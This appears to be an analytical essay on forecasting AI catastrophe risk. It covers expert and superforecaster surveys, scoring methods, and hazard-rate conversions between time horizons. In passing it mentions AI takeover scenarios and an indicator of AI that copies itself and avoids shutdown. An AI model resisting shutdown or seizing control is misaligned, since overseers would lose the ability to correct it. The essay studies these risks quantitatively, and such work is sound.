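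The choice of condition mattered about as much as the extra century. In another version of the question, participants assumed that world output had grown by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The superforecasters' medians stayed at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, but the experts' fell to 3% and 5%. One possible reason appeared in the institute's next study, where 10 of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk and 8 thought it would be a sign of lower risk. One of the 8 reasoned that people would only get growth like that from AI systems they had learned to control.

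### Twenty-two people and a thousand years

The next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. The two sides read background material, argued on a private forum, and met one-on-one by video to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants spent much of that time looking for events before 2030 that would change people's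 minds.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this more narrowly than most writers do, as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Billions of people living comfortably under permanent AI rule would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after deciding that some AI takeovers would leave humans alive.

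A collapse also only had to begin before 2100 to count. One sceptic raised a forecast partly because they noticed that a disaster this century would qualify even if humanity did not die out until 2220.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. But when the participants estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

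80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that superforecasters in the earlier tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. Two lines later, it reports that "even AI risk sceptics" saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes over a thousand years. The two figures come from different groups of people and cover different outcomes as well as different periods. They therefore don't show that 0.38% grows into 30% over a longer period, or that the two sides agree about AI and differ only about timing.

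The wider set has six outcomes. Three are human extinction, caused by deliberate human misuse of AI, by an AI's own intent, or by accident. The fourth is a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level. In the last two, people survive but are miserable, with life satisfaction in the median country below 4 out of 10. For comparison, the median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at 5.7. One of these two outcomes results from human misuse of AI, and the other from effects of AI that nobody intended. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about all six outcomes by 2100, so the effect of changing the date can be separated from the effect of widening the set of outcomes.

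| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The first three rows all end in 2100. Across them, widening the outcome reduces the ratio from 167 to less than 5, and the longer period then reduces it to 1.3. The gap in percentage points, however, is larger for both of the wider outcomes by 2100 than for existential catastrophe, and most of its fall comes with the longer period, which reduces it from 27 points to 10. How much of the agreement the longer period explains therefore depends on the measure, and when measured by the ratio, it explains less than the wider outcome does.

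The two groups may also have different harms in mind. When the sceptics estimated the six outcomes separately for the period to 2100, they gave less than 0.1% in total to the three kinds of extinction, 1% to the halving of the population, and 6.5% to the two kinds of misery. The concerned group gave 15.5% to extinction, 5% to the halving and 3% to misery. Nobody asked either group for the chance of extinction alone over a thousand years. If the sceptics expect later centuries to look like this one, they might still give extinction a very small chance, and the 40% and 30% would then mostly refer to different outcomes.

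The timing differs a great deal. The concerned group's medians were 35% for the period before 2100, 3% for 2100 to 2200, and 1% for 2200 to 3023. The sceptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as spreading their risk more evenly over the thousand years. That is true compared with the concerned group, but about half of the sceptics' risk still comes before 2200.

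Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced people as the main influence on events. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Not everyone thought this change would be bad.

The 405-year gap is surprising because the groups hardly differed on when the technology would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics expected the remaining tasks to be important and hard to automate, robots to improve slowly, and businesses to adopt new systems slowly. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI this century but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. One sceptic said they would see the risk very differently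 if the question were about the next three centuries instead of this one.

The institute picked participants because they disagreed about the risk by 2100, so the gap between them would have shrunk on almost any other question. Their answers about another period or another harm would be as far apart only if those answers correlated perfectly with their answers about 2100. This selection probably explains some of the convergence over a thousand years, and a group chosen for disagreeing about the year 3000 might agree much more about 2100.

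### What medians can and can't show

All the figures above are medians, the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. A median is a good summary of the answers to one question. Half the group gave that answer or a higher one, and a few answers of 90% have little effect on it. If each person's answers rise or stay level from one date to the next, the medians do too.

Comparing medians from *different* questions is riskier, because the person in the middle may not be the same. Suppose three forecasters estimate two risks:

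| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% |
| B | 5% | 10% |
| C | 6% | 3% |
| Median | 5% | 3% |

The median for AI is higher, yet two of the three forecasters think nuclear weapons are the greater risk. So the tournament's medians don't prove that most superforecasters changed their ranking between the 2030 and 2100 forecasts. To find out, we would have to count how many did.

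Adding a group's medians can also give misleading totals. The sceptics' three medians for successive periods add up to 39.6%, but their thousand-year figure is 30%, derived from a separate median of 70% for none of the outcomes happening. The concerned group's medians for the six separate outcomes by 2100 add up to 23.5%, well below the 35% they gave when asked about all six together. These mismatches could arise even if every forecaster was perfectly consistent. For the same reason, subtracting a group's 2030 median from its 2100 median gives only a rough idea of how much risk its members see between those dates.

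A median also doesn't show how worried the most worried people are. The sceptics' final estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and their mean, 0.46%, was about four times their median. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one person changing their mind can move it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by doing the arithmetic for each forecaster before taking the median. To find how much of the century's risk falls before 2050, for example, they would calculate that share for every forecaster and then report the median share.

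### Slow and rapid progress in Wave 9

The institute used this method in its most recent study of catastrophe. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves, and Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. Panellists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI in two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI by then matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

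| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid as a multiple of slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030. The ratio is understandably higher for 2030, since the slow scenario has hardly any dangerous AI by then. More interestingly, the ratio stops falling after 2050. If slow progress only postponed the same danger by a decade or two, the two rows should be converging by 2100. Experts seem to think that speed makes a lasting difference, and in their written reasons both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some may also see slow progress up to 2030 as a sign that very powerful AI might not arrive this century.

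Other effects of the speed of AI progress grow with time. The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI. For 2026, the median expert expected $31 billion with rapid progress, about 25% more than the $25 billion expected with slow progress. For 2031, the median expert expected $70 billion with rapid progress, about 50% more than the $46 billion expected with slow progress.

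The forecasters also expect smaller disasters to come sooner. The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this kind of event, whereas in the 2022 tournament they were less worried than experts about catastrophe. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. A ten-year risk assessment would therefore cover about half of the mid-century risk of a deadly accident or an expensive cyberattack, but much less of the risk of losing a tenth of humanity.

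The institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's estimated total risk of catastrophe this century. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Because the shares were calculated for each respondent, these medians can be read as a typical expert's view, unlike a ratio of two separate medians. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that by the end of the century it will be so involved in everything else that it will play a part in almost any catastrophe. That makes it harder to decide which catastrophes count as "caused by AI" when a question covers a longer period.

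The experts' 10% in the rapid scenario is lower than the 12% that AI experts in the tournament gave for 2100 without assuming rapid progress. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two panels contain different people and the tournament's experts included researchers who specialise in existential risk. Getting a single current estimate from Wave 9 also requires knowing how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that when the panel began, the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress by 2030, 28% to slow progress, and the rest to the scenario in between. A commenter disputes that summary of the answers. If these figures can be treated as probabilities, the risk of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 is about 4% if the middle scenario is as safe as the slow one, and about 8% if it is as dangerous as the rapid one.

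## Deciding how far ahead forecasts can be trusted

The Wave 9 panel's estimates for 2030 can be checked in four years and its estimates for 2100 in 74, but the 2030 estimates leave out most of the harm. A forecast to a later date covers more of the danger, but people have to act on it long before they can test it.

A forecasting question can be settled before its deadline if the event happens early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each. Bazir gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the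 Riemann hypothesis, with the AI model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The question about 2040 was therefore settled fourteen years early. That doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A question about a catastrophe, though, can be settled early only if the catastrophe happens, so a forecaster who gave a low figure has to wait out the whole period to be proved right.

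### How AI forecasts have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI progress. Three of these were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The results surprised both superforecasters, who had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts, who had given them 24.6%. For the olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

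The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So there is no simple correction, such as assuming that technology always arrives sooner than forecasters think.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. This makes it hard to test forecasts of catastrophe over short periods, because someone who always gives a 0% chance of disaster by next year will score almost perfectly until a disaster happens.

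Forecasts for a single year look better, at least for test scores. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025 from an AI Digest survey. Most respondents with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
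| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

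The median forecast was very close on two of the five tests and badly wrong on one. It was much less accurate about what happened outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what was forecast. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. A risk estimate depends more on effects like these than on test scores.

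The two exercises don't show that people can forecast AI one year ahead but not three, because they involved different people and different questions. The AI Digest's respondents correctly expected fast progress. Some also had a head start, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey.

### When the measure wears out

Even a forecast for the end of the same year can go out of date within weeks. METR measures the length of software tasks by how many hours a human expert would need to complete them. In Wave 8 of the LEAP panel, which opened on April 20, 2026, participants forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours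 for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had the same experience with a similar measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, up from about 5. But as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR had so few long tasks left to set that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is wider than the forecast's, so such a measurement could hardly show whether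 Cotra was right.

AI abilities remain hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading AI tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A question about a test score in 2035 may therefore have no useful answer by then. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that older long-range forecasts in other fields are also hard to score. Many are too vague, and agencies sometimes stop collecting the figures needed to check the precise ones.

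### Forecasts for ten and twenty-five years

For longer periods, the best evidence comes from forecasts about world politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which national borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

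Tetlock and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They also scored two mechanical rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

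| Subject and period | Specialists | Generalists | No change | True average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

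Accuracy fell as the time horizon lengthened, about two and a half times faster for forecasts about borders than for those about nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. The border specialists were no more accurate than the generalists at any time horizon.

The five-year row for nuclear weapons shows that a date can also be too near to reveal forecasting skill. Only one of the 42 cases changed within five years, so the specialists did no better than the rule that predicts no change. Their skill became visible only over ten years.

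Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and the period turned out to be calm. They also expect accuracy to fall faster where the rate of change is unstable, as it is in AI. As recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before it was proved they still expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that this slightly exaggerates the miss, because many users don't update their forecasts.

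The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to AI catastrophe. The nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). As long as a catastrophe hasn't happened, people who think it unlikely will have the better record, even if humanity was lucky.

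Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring as a partial remedy. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to an event that happens gets a penalty of −ln(*p*). If a catastrophe happens, the Brier score barely separates a forecast of 1% (0.98) from one of 0.1% (0.998), while the logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. This gives forecasters a reason to care about the difference between small probabilities, though nobody can use it to tell who was right until the outcome is known.

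It is hard to tell whether experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away, as people often complain, because few surveys have asked comparable people the same question more than once. If the complaint is right, experts' dates contain little information. The AI Impacts surveys put HLMI 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the date moved 13 years closer in a single year, whereas a date that always kept its distance would have moved a year later. But the median expert in Wave 8 expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century at all, which is again 24 years away. That panel used a different definition, and wording alone can change whether a forecast fits the complaint. In 2023, two versions of the HLMI question gave 17 and 34 years, and only the first is within the 15-to-25-year range.

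If experts always put AGI the same number of years away, that wouldn't prove they were careless, either. Suppose AGI depends on a breakthrough that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year. Until the breakthrough happened, the right forecast every year would be a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years.

### Using near-term questions to judge distant ones

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time, and the tournament so far gives little support for judging them by how well the forecasters do on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. Similarly, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later.

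The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration tried another approach, looking for events by 2030 that would change people's minds about the distant future. One of the best of these indicators was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that one of the top indicators would, on average, close about 5% of the disagreement over existential catastrophe by 2100, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents.

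In a small invented example of such a calculation, each person gives the probability that the indicator will occur and says what their risk estimate would become if it did and if it didn't.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Chance that the indicator occurs | 60% | 20% | |
| Risk estimate if it occurs | 22% | 3% | 19 |
| Risk estimate if it doesn't | 17% | 0.5% | 16.5 |

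Each person's two possible estimates have to average out to their present one. For the concerned person, 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 17 = 20, and for the sceptic, 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If we take the chance of the indicator to be 40%, midway between their two views, the expected gap afterwards is:

0.4 × 19 + 0.6 × 16.5 = 17.5

The indicator should therefore close 1.5 of the 19 points, or about 8% of the gap. If it occurs, the sceptic's estimate triples, but the gap stays the same because both people's estimates rise by two points.

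The arithmetic also shows why good indicators are hard to find. If both people had thought the indicator equally likely, the expected gap would have stayed at 19 points (unless the result could make the sceptic the more worried of the two). An indicator can be expected to narrow the gap between such people only if they disagree about whether it will occur. But the two sides in the collaboration had similar expectations about much of the near future, and topics that people often argue about, such as AI's near-term economic effects, turned out to be poor indicators.

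An indicator can still be useful to one person. The concerned person in the example should expect the indicator to move their estimate by 2.4 points on average (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3). Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would move it by 32 points on average (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20). By this simple measure, the indicator is 7.5% as informative as knowing the outcome. Using its own measure, the institute found that at least half the participants in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative or more.

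These numbers reflect what people in 2023 expected to learn, and they may learn more. Most of the collaboration's questions, and another set from the tournament, will have answers in 2030. If one side proves much better at forecasting AI over those seven years, that will be new evidence, though the institute leaves open how far to trust that side's forecasts for 2100.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

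Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored against the outcome for decades, so a tournament needs another way to reward careful thinking. The institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. Suppose two groups work separately on the same question, and each earns money by guessing the other's median forecast. If each group believes the other is competent and trying to find the truth, its best guess is the answer the evidence supports. Both groups therefore have a financial reason to research the question carefully.

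Reciprocal scoring fails when people expect others to be wrong. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, but expects everyone else to say 1%, will score best by answering 1%. The method doesn't reward knowledge that others lack or penalize a mistake that everyone makes. On the olympiad question, a participant who predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% exactly would have had a perfect reciprocal score, even though that forecast turned out to be badly wrong.

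The tournament reduced the first problem by asking for people's own beliefs separately from their predictions of others, but it offered no reward for the beliefs themselves. The superforecasters who were best at predicting others were much less worried about extinction from AI than superforecasters as a whole, but their success shows only that they understood the other participants, not AI. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range answers "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. That seems fair, although the people polled had studied the question for months.

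### Choosing the furthest date

A forecast can be checked only if people can tell, when the date comes, whether the event has happened. A count of deaths will still make sense in 2100, but a score on today's AI tests may not make sense in 2029. Questions about AGI are somewhere in between. The tournament made one of them checkable by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That is clear enough for 2030 but would be a poor choice for 2100, when he is unlikely to be alive.

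Before a forecast is trusted, forecasters should also have beaten simple rules when predicting similar subjects about as far ahead. Specialists have done so for the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years. Forecasts of AI test scores have a mixed record one year ahead and a poor one three years ahead, while forecasts of AI's effects on society have a poor record even one year ahead. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record at any distance.

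Where forecasts have no track record, analysts can check whether specialists still answer differently from non-specialists. In Tetlock's 1997 group, nuclear specialists and the others differed about the chance of nuclear war over 25 years, but gave nearly the same chances over 50 years (29% and 30%) and over a century (40% and 42%). Once the answers converge, a panel of specialists offers little more than a cheaper survey of non-specialists would.

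Extending a forecast to a later date should also cover enough additional harm to justify the loss of accuracy. The AI experts in the tournament's follow-up expected little more risk after 2100, so a forecast ending then was long enough for them, but it would have left out most of the risk that concerned the superforecasters.

How far ahead a forecast is usable depends on how much error is acceptable for the decision. Suppose a panel puts the risk of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 at 5%, but the true figure could be a tenth of that. A government that would prepare for any risk above 0.1% can still use the estimate, because even 0.5% is well over its threshold. An insurer setting a premium needs a more precise figure, so it should ask about a nearer date and a smaller loss.

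## Converting an estimate from one period to another

An insurer who needs a risk estimate for the next five years may find that the only published forecast runs to 2100. The arithmetic for scaling it down is simple, but the result depends on how the risk is spread over the period. The simplest assumption, that it is spread evenly, is usually wrong for AI.

### A constant yearly risk

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for a disaster stays at 1%, the chance of getting through one year without it is 99%, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The *cumulative risk*, the probability that the disaster happens at some point in the ten years, is the remaining 9.6%. This is slightly less than 10% because each year's 1% chance applies only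 if the disaster has not already happened.

If the risk builds up continuously instead of in yearly steps, the cumulative risk *R* over *T* years at a constant hazard rate *h* is:

R = 1 − exp(−hT)

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. To get the hazard rate from a published estimate, turn the formula round, using the natural logarithm ln:

h = −ln(1 − R) / T

For a 10% risk, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105. Dividing by 100 years gives a hazard rate of 0.105% a year, and dividing by 10 years gives 1.05% a year.

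| Estimate | Hazard rate per year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per century | 0.105% | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| 10% per decade | 1.05% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.99% |

Multiplying or dividing a risk estimate by the number of periods is accurate enough as long as the total stays small. For example, a 10% risk per century is about 1% per decade. But multiplying a 10% risk per decade by ten gives 100% per century, which wrongly implies that the event is certain.

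### Why the rate for AI is not constant

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. At a constant rate, the 2030 estimate would grow to about 0.001% by 2100, roughly 1/400 of the risk they gave. Converting the 2100 estimate back to 2030 in the same way gives 0.04%, roughly 400 times their estimate for that year.

When forecasters answer for several dates, we can calculate an average hazard rate for each stretch between them. If *R₁* is the cumulative risk by the earlier date, *R₂* the risk by the later one, and *n* the number of years in between, then:

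h = ln[(1 − R₁) / (1 − R₂)] / n

In Wave 9 of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, the median expert who assumed rapid AI progress gave a 5% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The average rate between those dates is ln(0.95 / 0.90) / 50, or about 0.1% a year. The same calculation for other forecasts gives these yearly rates:

| Forecast | Up to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
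|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Extinction, AI experts in 2022 | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Global catastrophe, experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Global catastrophe, experts in 2026, rapid progress | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These rates are rough because they come from medians, but their trends over time differ too much for rounding to explain. The superforecasters' rate keeps rising. The 2022 experts' rate jumps after 2030 and then falls gradually, while the rate under rapid progress stays level until 2050 and then halves.

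Assuming a constant rate works much better for the two Wave 9 scenarios than for the tournament. Under rapid progress, it converts the 1% by 2030 into 15% by 2100, compared with the experts' 10%. Under slow progress, it gives 1.3%, compared with their 2%. That result is close partly by luck, because the rate implied by the experts' forecasts more than doubles after 2030 and then falls back.

An average rate also doesn't show how risk changes within a period. Clancy (2023) faced this problem in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* when estimating the yearly risk from genetically engineered pandemics. Clancy assumed that the risk steps up once, when the technology for making worse pathogens arrives, and found several combinations of date and rate that fitted the tournament's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The combination Clancy chose for the superforecasters has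 almost no extinction risk until about 2038 and 0.0002% a year after that. For the experts, the step comes a year earlier, and the yearly risk after it is over a hundred times higher, at 0.0228%.

The superforecasters' rate adds up to about 0.012% over the 62 years from 2038 to 2100. This is close to the 0.01% that Hadshar lists as their direct answer, because Clancy fitted the rate to their answers. A constant rate would match the figure for 2100 equally well but would put about a fifth of the risk before 2038, when Clancy's version has almost none.

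The hazard rate might also rise gradually. The 2025 paper *The Economics of p(doom)* models a world where AI speeds up growth and the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows by a steady percentage, the hazard rate rises by a constant amount each year. Starting from zero, the cumulative hazard then grows with the square of time, so a 1% risk in the first decade becomes 63% over a century, compared with 9.6% at a constant hazard rate. Another version of the model caps the hazard rate, so it eventually levels off.

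A forecaster's estimate of annual risk can fall even if the world gets no safer. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 2% risk of disaster every year or no risk at all. Their estimate for the coming year is 1%, and a constant 1% annual risk would add up to 63% over a century. But their estimate for the century should be 43%, half of the 86% that a 2% annual risk produces. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that AI carries no risk, so their estimate of annual risk falls. This may partly explain why the experts' rate under rapid progress halves after 2050. By then, people would have lived alongside very capable AI for twenty years.

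Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a method for forecasting when AGI will arrive. The method starts with a guess at the chance of success in the first year of AI research and lowers it for each year of failure. It generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next try after *n* failures and no successes. That is 1 in 12 after ten failed years and 1 in 72 after seventy. The method's results depend heavily on the guess for the first year.

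### State risks and step risks

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates two kinds of danger that need different conversions. A *state risk* comes from being in a situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example. If nobody deflects them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new situation. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as a spike during or just after an event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

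Suppose a state risk and a step risk each come to 10% this century. If nothing changes, the state risk grows to 65% over a thousand years. If the step is certain to happen this century, the step risk is still 10% after a thousand years, because people take the step only once. To find the step risk for the next ten years, we need to know how likely the step is in that period. The risk is 10% if the step will certainly happen in those years and zero if it certainly won't, so we can't find it by dividing the century's risk by ten.

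EA Forum and McAleese both treat AI as a step risk. McAleese argues that once superintelligence exists, either the catastrophe has happened or people have a safe system powerful enough to remove the remaining dangers. This holds only if there is a single decisive transition and whoever controls the safe system uses it to protect everyone, and neither is certain. If each new generation of AI brings its own small danger, a long series of steps will look much like a state risk. Deliberate misuse is also closer to a state risk, since a terrorist could misuse a powerful system in any year it is available.

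The Wave 9 forecasts don't fit a single-step risk very well. Under rapid progress, AI matches or beats the best humans by 2030, so if the risk came from that step, most of it should be over soon afterwards. Yet the experts put about half of the century's risk after 2050. The forecasts could still fit a single step if the decisive one is superintelligence, which might come decades after AI matches the best humans.

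### Adding up over possible arrival dates

Whether the danger comes as a spike or builds up slowly, most of it can't begin until somebody builds a sufficiently capable system. An estimate of the risk by some date *D* therefore has to combine when the system might arrive with what might happen between then and *D*:

Risk by D = Σ P(arrival in year a) × P(catastrophe between a and D, given arrival in year a)

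The symbol Σ means adding up the terms for every year *a* from now until *D*. The formula leaves out harm from AI that falls short of the chosen milestone, so that harm has to be added separately.

In an invented example, an AI system has a 30% chance of arriving in 2035, a 30% chance of arriving in 2045, a 20% chance of arriving in 2055, and a 20% chance of never arriving. The example has four versions. In the first three, the system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, and the catastrophe comes immediately in the first version, ten years after arrival in the second, and twenty years after arrival in the third. In the fourth, the hazard rate is 0.5% a year from arrival onwards. Each cell in the table gives the contribution to the total risk.

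| Arrival | At once | After 10 years | After 20 years | 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 (30%) | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 2045 (30%) | 3% | 3% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 2055 (20%) | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| **Risk by 2060** | **8%** | **6%** | **3%** | **6.2%** |
| **Risk by 2100** | **8%** | **8%** | **8%** | **19.6%** |

A twenty-year lag between a system's arrival and the harm it causes lowers the risk of harm by 2060 from 8% to 3%, but the system is just as dangerous, because the other five percentage points of risk come after 2060. A long lag is quite plausible, since the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI was much more likely to be vastly better than humans thirty years after high-level machine intelligence than two years after it.

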